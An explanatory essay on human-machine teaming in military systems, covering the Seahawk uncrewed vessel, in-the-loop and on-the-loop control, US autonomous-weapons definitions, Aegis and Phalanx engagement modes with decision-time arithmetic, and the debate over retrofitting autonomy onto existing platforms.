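# Human-machine teaming in military systems: building autonomy on existing platforms, and the limits for safety

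## What human-machine teaming means in the armed forces

Human-machine teaming is the division of a military task between people and machines that act partly on their own. In October 2026, for example, the US Navy confirmed that the Seahawk, a 42-metre, 145-ton uncrewed surface vessel, had gone to sea with the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts. According to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, this was the first time a deployed carrier group had sailed with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on another ship. The article dates the carrier's departure from San Diego to 8 October, while The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) dates it to late September and gives the Middle East as the destination.

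The Navy has not said what the Seahawk is there to do. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* points out that Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao named neither the vessel nor its equipment when he spoke about the deployment on 14 October, though he asked his audience to "imagine having more guns out there". The vessel's maker, Leidos, and a person who spoke to Bloomberg identified it as the Seahawk. When Leidos delivered it in 2021, it carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, but no weapons. Some months before the deployment, analysts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* expected it to be used for surveillance and perhaps electronic warfare. One of them, the retired Navy captain Bradley Martin, doubted that the Navy was ready to fire weapons from it, but thought the crews would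 study how it might carry missiles. In Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment*, a serving captain, Garrett Miller, said its job was to widen the area of sea that the group can watch, and that it must keep pace with the group. On the public evidence, the Seahawk is a sensor used by sailors on other ships.

Definitions of human-machine teaming differ. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, found the field in a "deep definitional crisis". The study sets a demanding standard. People and machine must depend on each other, communicate in both directions, share an understanding of the situation and pass tasks back and forth as the work changes. By that standard, even the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed fighter, fell short of being a teammate in early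 2024. The British defence ministry uses a looser definition, the "effective integration" of people, artificial intelligence and robotics into fighting systems. The study applies this definition to a drone operator whose image-recognition software finds a target for the artillery, and it fits, although the software is plainly a tool.

The loose sense of "human-machine teaming" is more useful for questions of safety, because software that picks out a target can get the wrong people killed whether or not it counts as a teammate.

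Teaming in that sense has three common forms. A crew may supervise an automated weapon, as sailors have done for decades with Aegis and Phalanx, which defend ships against missiles. A crewed platform may direct uncrewed ones, as the *Theodore Roosevelt* group is practising with the Seahawk. Or software may advise a commander, who then gives the orders. The leading US example is the Maven Smart System, which helps staffs with intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon made it a formal programme in March 2026. Such software can, however, go from advising to commanding. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that once software assigns targets to drones and decides when they strike, it is making the lethal decision, and policy should treat it as a weapon itself.

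### An attack, step by step

Dividing an attack into steps makes it easier to see what the humans and machines in a team each do. Armed forces call this sequence the kill chain. They divide it in different ways, but six steps are enough here: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Take a warship that meets an unknown aircraft.

1. **Detect.** The radar picks up an echo that stands out from the background.
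2. **Track.** The combat system joins successive echoes into a *track*, the running record of one object's position, course, speed and presumed identity.
3. **Identify.** The crew or the software works out what the object is, from its speed and route, its radio emissions and whether it answers a coded query that friendly aircraft can answer.
4. **Decide.** Someone, or a rule that someone wrote earlier, settles whether to attack this object and with what.
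5. **Fire.** The ship launches a missile and guides it, or the missile guides itself.
6. **Assess.** The crew or the system checks whether the missile hit. If the aircraft is still coming, the sequence starts again.

Each step takes its input from the steps before it, so an early mistake is presented to the decision-maker as fact. This happens even without automation. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire based on these consistent reports, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

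Ramos thinks that software might have helped him by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He opposes software that makes the decision instead of informing it. He also thinks the setting matters a great deal. Open ocean and high altitude hold few objects, and sensors can tell them apart fairly easily. On a street in a war zone, a child crouching by the roadside may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. The six steps are the same in both settings, but identification is far harder on the street.

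### In the loop and on the loop

Two terms describe a person's role in this chain. With a *human in the loop*, the machine may detect, track and identify targets by itself, but it does not attack until a person approves that attack. With a *human on the loop*, the machine carries out the whole sequence, including firing, while a person watches and can stop it.

The difference is clearest when the person does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or a broken radio link. A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop does, unless its designers have added a rule that stops it when contact is lost.

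The same machine can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can carry out an entire mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. The operator's role therefore depends partly on how a force chooses to use the weapon, and the force can change that role without altering the airframe.

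US doctrine already allows for such a change. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a targeting manual that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The manual contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is consistent with the manual only if it refers to current systems.

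### Uncrewed and autonomous

"Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard, while "autonomous" means that the machine does some task without a person controlling it. The Seahawk is sometimes steered by a person and sometimes steers itself. *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026), a Navy photograph from April, shows a sailor running the vessel by remote control through a "local teleoperated control system". *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (ExecutiveBiz, 2026), which relays the maker's account, lists collision avoidance, automatic detours around restricted areas and a switch to backup communications when the main link fails. In tests, the vessel also reached its assigned waypoints without GPS.

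Those tasks are all seamanship, and a vessel that can cross an ocean unaided may have no part in choosing a target. A warship with hundreds of people aboard can also carry a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Calling a system "autonomous" therefore explains little unless one also specifies which task it performs alone and where that task falls in the chain.

An aircraft with no one on board can still need several people to operate it. CSIS reports that in Ukraine, a strike by a single small drone, flown by a pilot who watches its camera feed, typically takes three to six people, including an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

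### The American definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, provides the most widely cited official definitions. They are based on who performs the fourth step of the chain, selecting the target.

An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* selects targets by itself, but its operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive counts a supervised weapon of this kind as fully autonomous.

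| US category | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing | Nearest common phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | The weapon attacks only what the operator has already selected | Human in the loop |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | The weapon | The attack goes ahead | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | The attack goes ahead, and nobody is in a position to stop it | Human out of the loop |

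A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, as long as a person chooses what it attacks, even if machines carry out nearly every other step. It may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch also qualify, provided that the crew follows procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will detect only the selected target.

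A single choice by the operator can cover several targets. The phrase "in the loop" fits this case less well, because nobody has to approve each shot. The directive limits the choice to a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks; a type of tank is too broad. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original order allows the drones to hunt for the tanks one by one.

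The directive's definitions can also overlap, because it defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what its users intend it to do. A drone like the Altius, which can act alone but reportedly operates with a person approving each attack, could fit both definitions.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are, so it does not cover the Seahawk as Leidos delivered it. If the Navy added the guns that Cao spoke of, the directive's definitions would apply, and some kinds of autonomous weapon would also need approval from senior Pentagon officials. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

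### New autonomy on old platforms

Autonomy usually enters service as an addition to existing platforms, as on the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*. The ship dates from the 1980s and is now the first US carrier with an Unmanned Air Warfare Center, according to Defense News' *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in unmanned air warfare center* (2026). The centre will support the MQ-25A, an uncrewed tanker aircraft that is to refuel other planes so that crewed fighters don't have to. Adding equipment for autonomy to a ship, aircraft, vehicle or weapon already in service is called a *retrofit*, and the platform that receives it is a *fielded platform*.

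Software follows the same pattern. CSIS complains that American work on software for coordinating forces is overwhelmingly spent on getting older systems to exchange data. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* summarises Pentagon guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, that directs the department to prefer existing software and platforms over developing or buying new ones. The guidance covers military software in general and does not single out weapons.

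For the Seahawk, by contrast, Leidos kept the hull form of an earlier prototype, the Sea Hunter, but reworked the mechanical and electrical systems so that they could run for months without maintenance or a crew. "We didn't just put an autonomous navigation system onto an existing ship," said Dan Brintzinghoffer, then a vice president of the company. The result is close to a *clean-sheet design*, a system planned from the start for autonomous or uncrewed use.

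There are three main views on how armed forces should adopt autonomy. Supporters of retrofitting want to add it in steps to platforms whose behaviour crews and engineers already know. Advocates of clean-sheet design, including CSIS, argue that it is easier to build around modern sensors and uncrewed systems first and connect the old equipment later. A third group wants states to settle what control people must keep over the use of force before autonomy spreads further on either old or new platforms. Human Rights Watch (2023), which belongs to this group, calls for national laws and an international treaty.

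Four questions are in dispute. Does the record of automated ship defence carry over to other weapons and places? Can a supervisor still step in when the machines are faster and more numerous? Does the safety evidence for a platform still hold after engineers modify the platform? Do the review rules cover increases in autonomy that come from a series of small changes, none of which looks like a new weapon?

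## How warships already share the fight with machines

Since the 1980s, warships have carried weapons that can select targets and fire at them without a person approving each shot, mainly to shoot down missiles. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system already work this way under defined conditions, although the debate over autonomous weapons often treats them as a future development. Phalanx is a single gun with its own radar. Aegis connects the radar, computers and missiles of an entire cruiser or destroyer, and the crew can adjust in fine detail how much it does alone.

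### From radar echo to missile launch

The U.S. Navy first deployed Aegis in 1983, aboard the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga*. Its main sensor is the AN/SPY radar, which steers its beams electronically from flat antennas fixed to the ship. According to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time.

The radar sends its detections to a computer called Command and Decision. The computer merges data from several sensors into a single track file (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). It then compares the tracks with the *doctrine statements* that the crew has entered. Each statement is a rule for what the combat system should do with any track that meets certain conditions.

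*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the Naval War College, describes these rules as "if-then" statements. They can test an object's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, how close to the ship it will pass, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. They can also test the identity assigned to it so far and its response to the coded "friend or foe" query.

When a track meets all the conditions in a rule, the system carries out the action the rule prescribes. If that action is an attack, another computer, the Weapon Control System, calculates when to launch and where the interceptor will meet the target. Depending on how the crew wrote the rule, the system then either readies the missiles and waits for a sailor to push the fire button, or completes the engagement itself (Calfee 2003, *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information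 Center*).

Doctrine also governs much of what happens before any decision to shoot. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, describes doctrine statements as a way for operators to fit the radar, decision and weapons programs to the tactical situation. Calfee, a Navy lieutenant who interviewed air-defence instructors for his thesis, lists three kinds that involve no weapons. One automatically sends the coded query to aircraft at chosen ranges and bearings. Another labels tracks by altitude, speed and course, typically to pick out airliners, which fly predictably. A third, drop-track doctrine, removes false contacts from the screens so that sailors don't waste time on them.

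These more basic rules matter for human control because even a sailor who approves every shot by hand relies on a display where rules have labelled the contacts and removed some of them. If a drop-track rule removes a real aircraft as clutter, the sailor won't see it on the screen and so can't assess it.

### Writing a rule

The crew begins writing doctrine months before a deployment. A board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis studies the planned missions and the intelligence on the region, then recommends doctrine statements to the captain, who approves them. Montgomery says the crew should revise the statements when the ship moves to a region with different threats. A destroyer in the Persian Gulf may therefore have different statements from one of the same class in the western Pacific.

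The board groups the statements into packages. Some are for when the crew has time to examine each contact, and others are for a saturation attack, in which too many missiles arrive at once for people to keep up. The captain can activate a whole package with one button. When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew disables the weapons and runs the rules against local traffic to check whether anything ordinary would have triggered a launch.

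Here is an invented doctrine statement in plain words:

> If an object is in the air, between 5 and 25 km away, below 60 metres, moving faster than 250 metres per second, and on a course that will pass within 2 km of this ship, and it has given no friendly answer to the coded query, then assign two missiles to it and fire.

An airliner cruising at 10,000 metres would fail the altitude test, and a Navy helicopter flying home low with a broken transponder, the device that answers the query, would fail the speed test. But a friendly fighter returning low and fast with the same fault would meet all six conditions, and the ship would fire at it. The board could prevent this by excluding a corridor for returning aircraft, but only if someone anticipated the case.

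If the rule instead ended with "prepare two missiles and wait for an order", the computer would do nearly all the same work, but no missile would launch until a sailor approved it.

Several rules may apply to one track, and a crew that understands each rule separately may not foresee their combined effect. Montgomery, who interviewed Aegis operators, attributes much of their limited confidence in the system to a poor understanding of how the rules combine and to radar errors. Radar can miss real objects or show false ones in turbulent air and near cluttered coasts. The radar's error rate is classified, so an outsider can't tell whether the operators are too cautious.

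### Four settings, and who chooses them

Aegis has four attack settings, which differ in how much of the *firing solution* (when and where to launch) the computer calculates and whether the computer can launch without an order.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Detects and tracks | Pick the track, work through the firing solution and order the shot |
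| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution as well | Complete the preparation and order the shot |
| Auto SM (Standard Missile) | Does more of the preparation | Take a positive action, such as pressing the fire button |
| Auto-Special | Prepares the shot and fires | Nothing, though a person can still stop it |

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop. Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop, in the terms introduced earlier.

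The captain can assign different settings to different threats. One rule might use Auto SM against aircraft while another uses Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning. The same crew would then be in the loop for one track and on the loop for another at the same time.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine or delegate that power in writing to the tactical action officer. This officer directs the fight from the ship's combat information center, the room that holds the radar displays and weapon controls. *AEGIS CIC Air Defense Simulation Thesis*, a paper drawn from Calfee's work, puts the air-defence team there at 11 people when a cruiser coordinates the defence of a battle group.

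In a simulator demonstration at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, a practised team took well under a minute in manual mode to select a track and launch a missile. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds. Manual mode is fast enough for many encounters, and captains may sail for months with no weapons doctrine active, keeping tested rules ready to activate if a fight looks likely.

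Montgomery describes this restraint as a "deliberate human break" that the Navy places before the launch, although the system could continue on its own. Her interviewees gave two reasons for it. Most officers regard the decision to kill as part of the captain's responsibility, which a machine cannot take over. They also don't trust Aegis enough to let it fire without a human command. Better radar or clearer software might increase their trust, but would not change their view of the captain's responsibility.

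### Stopping a shot

Under Auto-Special, a person who wants to veto an attack has to act.

The most basic control is a key called the Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is out or turned to red, the launchers receive no voltage and can't fire a missile, whatever the computer has ordered. Turning it to green allows them to fire. In the Dahlgren demonstration, the officer turned the key to green for each shot and back to red as soon as the missile had launched, even with Auto-Special active. The human was formally only on the loop, but the system couldn't fire until the officer turned the key.

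After the launch, the crew can still send an abort command that destroys the interceptor in flight, which takes a few seconds.

Both controls have limits. The key holds back every launcher it controls, so an officer who turns it to spare one doubtful track also prevents the ship from firing missiles at the others. The abort command is more selective, but someone must first notice the mistake, and a short interceptor flight leaves little time for that. Both controls work best when the crew already suspects something is wrong.

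### A gun that corrects its own aim

Phalanx, a six-barrelled, 20-millimetre gun under a white dome that holds its radars, is a ship's last defence against missiles. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says weapons of this kind are designed to respond automatically, faster than humans can react.

The Phalanx gun uses two radars, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. One searches continuously for new targets. When an object's movement matches a pattern in the gun's library of threats, Phalanx opens fire at 75 rounds a second. The second radar tracks both the target and the bullets. While the gun fires, the computer repeatedly measures how far the stream of bullets is from the incoming missile and shifts the aim to close the gap. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls this closed-loop fire control.

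Phalanx then checks whether it has destroyed the target. According to the U.S. Navy, it is the only close-in weapon in service that performs every step itself, from searching to assessing the kill. A single mount on the deck carries out all six steps of the kill chain, which on Aegis involve a room full of people and several computers.

Crews can operate Phalanx in two main modes. In manual mode, it identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator shoots. In automatic mode, it fires without waiting for the operator. The crew can control it from a panel near the gun or one in the combat information center, and an operator can break off an attack with a manual override.

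Operators have very little time to use the override. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the gun under automatic control ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and begins firing at about 3,600. A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 306 metres per second, would travel between those points in 18 seconds and reach the ship 12 seconds later. At 850 metres per second, those times fall to about 6 and 4 seconds. An operator who begins to question the target only when the gun fires will almost certainly be too late.

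The crew makes its important decision earlier than with Aegis, and that decision is much cruder. It is largely whether to switch the gun to automatic. Whoever compiled the library of patterns decides more of what counts as a threat.

### How many seconds remain for a decision

Aegis is meant to stop missiles farther out than Phalanx, but its crew is short of time too, largely because of the shape of the Earth. A missile skimming the waves stays hidden behind the horizon until it is quite close. For a radar at height h₁ and a missile at height h₂, both in metres, the greatest distance at which the radar can see the missile is roughly:

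**Radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)**

The formula adds two distances: from the radar to the horizon, and from the horizon to the missile. On a sphere of radius R, the horizon is about √(2Rh) from an object at height h. For the Earth, with a radius of 6,371 km, this distance is 3.57 × √h in kilometres, with h in metres. Radar reaches a little farther because the atmosphere bends its waves slightly downwards. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger, which raises the factor to 4.12.

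In an illustrative case, a ship's radar stands 15 metres above the water and detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 km away. The ship must intercept the missile by the time it is 5 km away, so it has to act while the missile covers about 20 km. Forming a reliable track and flying an interceptor out to the 5 km point take a total of 13.6 seconds.

| | Missile at 306 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
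|---|---|---|
| Time to cover the 20 km | about 66 s | about 24 s |
| Tracking and interceptor flight | 13.6 s | 13.6 s |
| Left for deciding | about 52 s | about 10 s |
| Share per missile in a salvo of four | about 13 s | about 2.5 s |

The faster missile flies less than three times as fast but leaves only a fifth of the time for a decision, because the 13.6 seconds are the same at any missile speed. Subtracting them leaves 52.4 of the slower missile's 66 seconds, but only 10.4 of the faster missile's 24.

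A higher radar helps only moderately. At 30 metres instead of 15, it would detect the missile at about 32 km, and the time to decide how to respond to the fast one would rise from 10 seconds to 18. Engineers can't raise a ship's main radar very far, and because of the square root in the formula, each extra metre adds less range than the one before. An aircraft overhead that passes its radar data to the ship would add much more time, if one is there.

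Dividing by four is a simplification because it assumes that the missiles appear together and that one person considers them one after another. A captain can approve a response to all four at once, and trained crews share the work. But approving a group response means relying on something the missiles have in common, which is close to applying a rule.

Calfee's simulation gives an aggressive decision-maker up to 15 seconds to classify a contact, a balanced one up to 20 and a cautious one up to 30. Calfee set these limits after consulting air-defence experts but had no experimental data for them, so they are only informed guesses. Many decisions in the simulation take less than the maximum, but an officer who took the full 15 seconds would be too late against the 850 m/s missile in the example.

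The same simulation shows the danger of waiting to fire. The ship fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. If those chances are independent, a pair stops its missile 91% of the time, but against four missiles, all four pairs succeed only about 69% of the time. A crew that fires early may have time to shoot again at any missile that gets through, but one that spends the whole window deciding has only one attempt before it must rely on Phalanx.

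Crews have since faced a similar problem in combat, during the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US Fifth Fleet, told CBS that an anti-ship ballistic missile travels at about Mach 5, according to Rev's transcript of the broadcast, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*. The Palestine Chronicle reported his estimate that the missile hits about 75 seconds after launch, and that a destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 of those seconds to decide. Such a missile climbs high and comes down steeply, so the horizon hides it less than it hides a sea-skimmer, but the captain has about as little time to decide as in the supersonic example.

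Crews have to make several judgments in those seconds. Robertson, who commanded the destroyer USS *Carney*, told Task & Purpose that his crew had to determine whether the missile was coming towards them and whether they could reach it, and then make sure that nobody was on deck near the launchers. The *Carney*'s experience shows that trained people can act within such limits, but not that they had time to reconsider whether the object was a missile at all.

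Montgomery thinks the Navy's preference for a human in the loop has become dangerous for this reason. She opens her paper with a fictional destroyer on a peacetime patrol near a Chinese outpost. Its crew has set Aegis to require permission before firing, and supersonic missiles sink the ship because the crew takes too long to respond. The arithmetic behind the story is sound, since at Mach 3, the speed she gives the missiles, the example above would leave about 6 seconds for a decision. The story doesn't show how often a ship would meet such an attack without warning.

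Montgomery acknowledges that the opposite error is dangerous too. On a tense patrol, an accidental launch could look like an attack and start the fighting that the ship was there to deter. A captain who keeps the key on red accepts a greater risk to the ship to reduce that danger. Software can't determine which risk is worse on a given day, because the answer depends on politics, intelligence and orders as well as on what the radar shows.

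### Where human judgment sits

With 10 seconds available, or 2.5 for each missile, a person can confirm that the system is behaving as expected and perhaps stop an obvious mistake, but doesn't have time to weigh the case for each shot. Most of the human judgment therefore has to come earlier, when the board writes the doctrine statements and the captain decides which to activate. The officer with the key adds a last check. In Phalanx, even more of the judgment falls to the engineers who designed it and the person who switches it to automatic.

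Rear Admiral David Hahn saw nothing strange in this arrangement when he spoke to the Center for Public Integrity as head of the Office of Naval Research. As a young officer he had served on a submarine whose computers helped control its nuclear reactor. The crew's job was to supervise and step in, he said, but "many times you're not fast enough", and the machine had to stop the chain reaction first. The comparison is fair on speed but weaker on consequences, since a reactor that shuts down by mistake usually just inconveniences the crew, while a missile launched by mistake may kill people. Automatic firing therefore needs a stronger justification than automatic shutdown, and for ship defence that justification has rested on a few features of the task.

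- The targets are mainly incoming missiles. They carry nobody, and they fly lower, faster or more steeply than most other things in the sky, so that a rule can describe them reasonably well. Destroying one by mistake costs little, provided that it really is a missile.
- Full automation lasts a short time. Captains activate it when they expect an attack and can switch it off afterwards, which limits how long an unforeseen object has to wander into the rule.
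- A trained crew is aboard. Its members know the local traffic and the orders of the day, can cut off the weapons by hand, and will suffer themselves if the defence fails.
- The task is narrow. The system protects a ship against threats coming towards it, in surroundings that usually hold few objects, and does not go looking for enemies elsewhere.

These features do not rule out mistakes. Crews using Aegis and Patriot, the Army's air-defence missile system, have shot down civilian and friendly aircraft. But together, the features explain why automatic ship defence attracted little opposition for decades and why US policy exempts such defences from senior review when operators supervise them.

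The conditions also depend on each other. An opinion piece in The American Mind, a conservative magazine, defends automatic engagement of missiles too fast for any operator, but would require a human to authorise each attack if the same system were used in a crowded city such as Tehran. The weapon and its reaction time could be the same in both places, but, as Ramos pointed out, identifying targets would be much harder in the city.

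Even at sea, upgrading an existing weapon can widen the range of targets it engages. The current version of Phalanx, Block 1B, adds an electro-optical sensor that lets it engage helicopters and small, fast boats as well as missiles. These targets may have people aboard, and a civilian helicopter or fishing boat can be much easier to mistake for a hostile one than for a cruise missile.

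## The case for building on systems already in service

When the US Navy added an electro-optical sensor to Phalanx, it kept a gun that it already owned and gave it new abilities. Supporters of retrofitting want autonomy to spread through the armed forces in much the same way. They include naval commanders, research agencies, manufacturers and think tanks, and most of them defend only the part of the argument that concerns their own work. Assembled from their separate statements, it has five premises:

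1. Adding autonomy to an existing platform takes less time and money than developing a new one.
2. Crews and engineers already know the platform and its faults.
3. People can stay aboard while the autonomy is unproven, and take over if it fails.
4. Experience with converted platforms shows designers what the next generation needs.
5. The supply chains, training and command arrangements already exist.

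If all five hold, an armed force should start with the systems it already has and leave new designs until later. But a given project may satisfy only two or three of them.

### Who argues for what

DIACC's *Tapping into ‘In Reach’ Capacity*, an essay for a conference of air force chiefs in Dubai, makes the plainest argument about cost. It argues that converting old crewed aircraft takes little new capital because the air force has already paid for them, and that retired aircraft can return to service without the air force having to find pilots. The air force must still pay for fuel, spare parts and inspections, however, and the essay gives no figures for these or for the conversion. Keeping an aircraft flying near the end of its structural life could cost more than buying a small new drone.

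At a conference in May 2025, Rear Admiral Michael Mattis, who commands a US naval task force in Europe, argued that the quick way to reach the "next level of autonomy" is to use existing platforms that industry can improve fast (Eisenberg, 2025, *Low-cost. Attritable. No Regrets*). He also asked for "attritable" systems, which means cheap enough to lose. That excludes ships such as destroyers, so by existing platforms he probably meant drones that companies already make, rather than ships that the Navy already sails.

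Supporters of retrofitting use "existing" to mean both systems already in service and systems already on the market. A drone from a manufacturer's catalogue may be quick to buy, but military crews don't know its faults and depots don't stock its parts, so it lacks the familiarity and support that the rest of the argument relies on.

People tend not to argue for the value of familiarity, perhaps because it seems obvious. The reasoning would be that if engineers change one part of a helicopter that has flown for decades, and the helicopter then behaves oddly, they would suspect the new part first, whereas in a new aircraft the fault could lie anywhere. Writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) make a related point in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*. Repeated trials in real conditions teach people where the machines in a team break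 down, which people need to know before they can trust them. That applies to new software as much as to the vehicle, so a crew that knows how its ship handles under a human helmsman still has to learn how it handles under a computer.

The Black Hawk transport helicopter is the clearest example of people staying aboard. Its maker, Sikorsky, has fitted one with software that can fly it with or without a pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) quotes Rich Benton, a Sikorsky vice president, describing the Army's aim as "pilot-supported autonomy". The software grew out of a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. The programme's name, Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System, also implies an aircrew in the cockpit.

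A person in the cockpit can correct the software during tests, training flights and routine transport. But one of the main reasons for automating a helicopter is to send it where a crew would probably die, and on those flights nobody is aboard to take over. The ability of a person to correct the software therefore supports the way an armed force tests autonomy much better than the way it may eventually use it.

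Several organisations present their conversions as a first stage in developing new designs. The U.S. Navy (2022) used two converted commercial ships as test beds for its planned classes of medium and large uncrewed vessels. Shield AI (2025), an American company whose software has flown a converted target drone, expects the results to inform the Navy's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that are to fly with crewed fighters. In its essay, DIACC likewise expects operators who modify old aircraft to learn things that designers can use later. How much designers can learn from a conversion depends on how closely the converted machine resembles the planned one. Engineers can use a target drone to learn how to hand control from a person to software, but not how well a new jet will withstand carrier service.

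Greg Avicola, a DARPA programme manager, argues for using existing command arrangements. In Defense One's *Uncrewed battle groups?*, he proposes that the Navy keep its present destroyers, with their Aegis radars, and use them to remotely command missiles carried on small uncrewed vessels. The Navy would then not need to put an Aegis radar on a $20 million boat, and the uncrewed vessels would sail by themselves under the group's human commander.

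In *Unalone and Unafraid*, a report for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, Patt and Clark also want to combine today's forces with uncrewed systems that are already available, but they would have the forces change their tactics to suit the machines. They draw on factories and warehouses, where they say a company gets robots working fastest by rearranging the work around them instead of building robots to replace people in the old routine. If they are right, existing habits are an obstacle even though existing ships and staffs are useful. DIACC concedes something similar in its essay, where it expects uncrewed aircraft to enter service only as fast as an air force can develop the doctrine, tactics and infrastructure for them.

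### How widely the practice is accepted

Few people in this debate want armed forces to discard what they own. In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a guide from the British think tank RUSI and the American Special Competitive Studies Project, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) expect new machines to join existing forces more often than they replace them. They compare this with the arrival of the tank, after which armies still had infantry, but it made up a smaller share of the force and more of it moved in wheeled or tracked vehicles. They also warn that the machines may need so much repair and support that an army frees up fewer personnel than it hoped.

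Supporters of building on existing systems disagree about where the process should end. Avicola can imagine a battle group that is "completely autonomous", and his office at DARPA has built a new vessel, the 55-metre *Defiant*, under a programme called No Manning Required Ship. In 2020 Thomas Modly, then acting Navy secretary, thought that autonomy might increase the need for crewed ships. Patt and Clark would keep conventional long-term development for crewed platforms and adopt uncrewed ones through faster experiments with equipment already on hand. They present these experiments as a reversal of normal Pentagon practice, in which planners define a future system and engineers then develop it.

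### What official policy prefers

American procurement law has favoured existing products for decades. MITRE's *Leveraging Streamlined Acquisition* (2025) traces the preference for commercial products and services to an act of 1994. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, strengthened that preference in reforms on 7 November 2025. The department's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* makes commercial products and "non-developmental items" the default for buyers to consider, and gives priority to equipment that arrives faster, even if it does not meet every requirement.

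Congress then put a similar rule into the annual defence act. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) reports that section 1822 requires the Pentagon to use commercial products, commercial services and non-developmental items as far as practicable. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, commercial buying used to be just a preference and is now effectively the procedural starting point.

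These rules support the first premise, on speed and cost, but they do not require the armed forces to retrofit existing platforms. A buyer can satisfy them with a commercial drone that no soldier has operated. Non-developmental items come closer to a fielded platform, because in US procurement law the term covers items that a government already uses, including those that need only minor modification. Installing autonomy on a warship could easily go beyond a minor modification.

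The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the September instruction that puts existing software and platforms before new ones, goes further towards reuse. Under its "Default to Enterprise Reuse" principle, source code, interfaces and algorithms written for one programme should normally be available to the rest of the department. The instruction covers software embedded in equipment as well as office systems. Its "platforms" are the computing environments on which developers build and run programs, so it does not cover whether to keep old ships or aircraft.

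Autonomy software written to steer one boat is a natural candidate for steering the next. Industry already reuses software across vehicles. According to The Aviationist's *BQM-177A, Airbus DT25 Target Drones Test Flown with Hivemind AI* (2025), Shield AI's Hivemind software has flown two kinds of target drone, a large jet drone, and an uncrewed version of the Lakota helicopter.

The instruction applies the same principle to evidence. Officials who authorise software are to accept records that another part of the department has already produced, such as security scans and lists of components, instead of repeating the assessment. This is sensible for what those records cover. A scan that finds no known security weakness in a navigation program is still valid when the program moves to another ship, but it is not evidence that the program can steer either ship safely.

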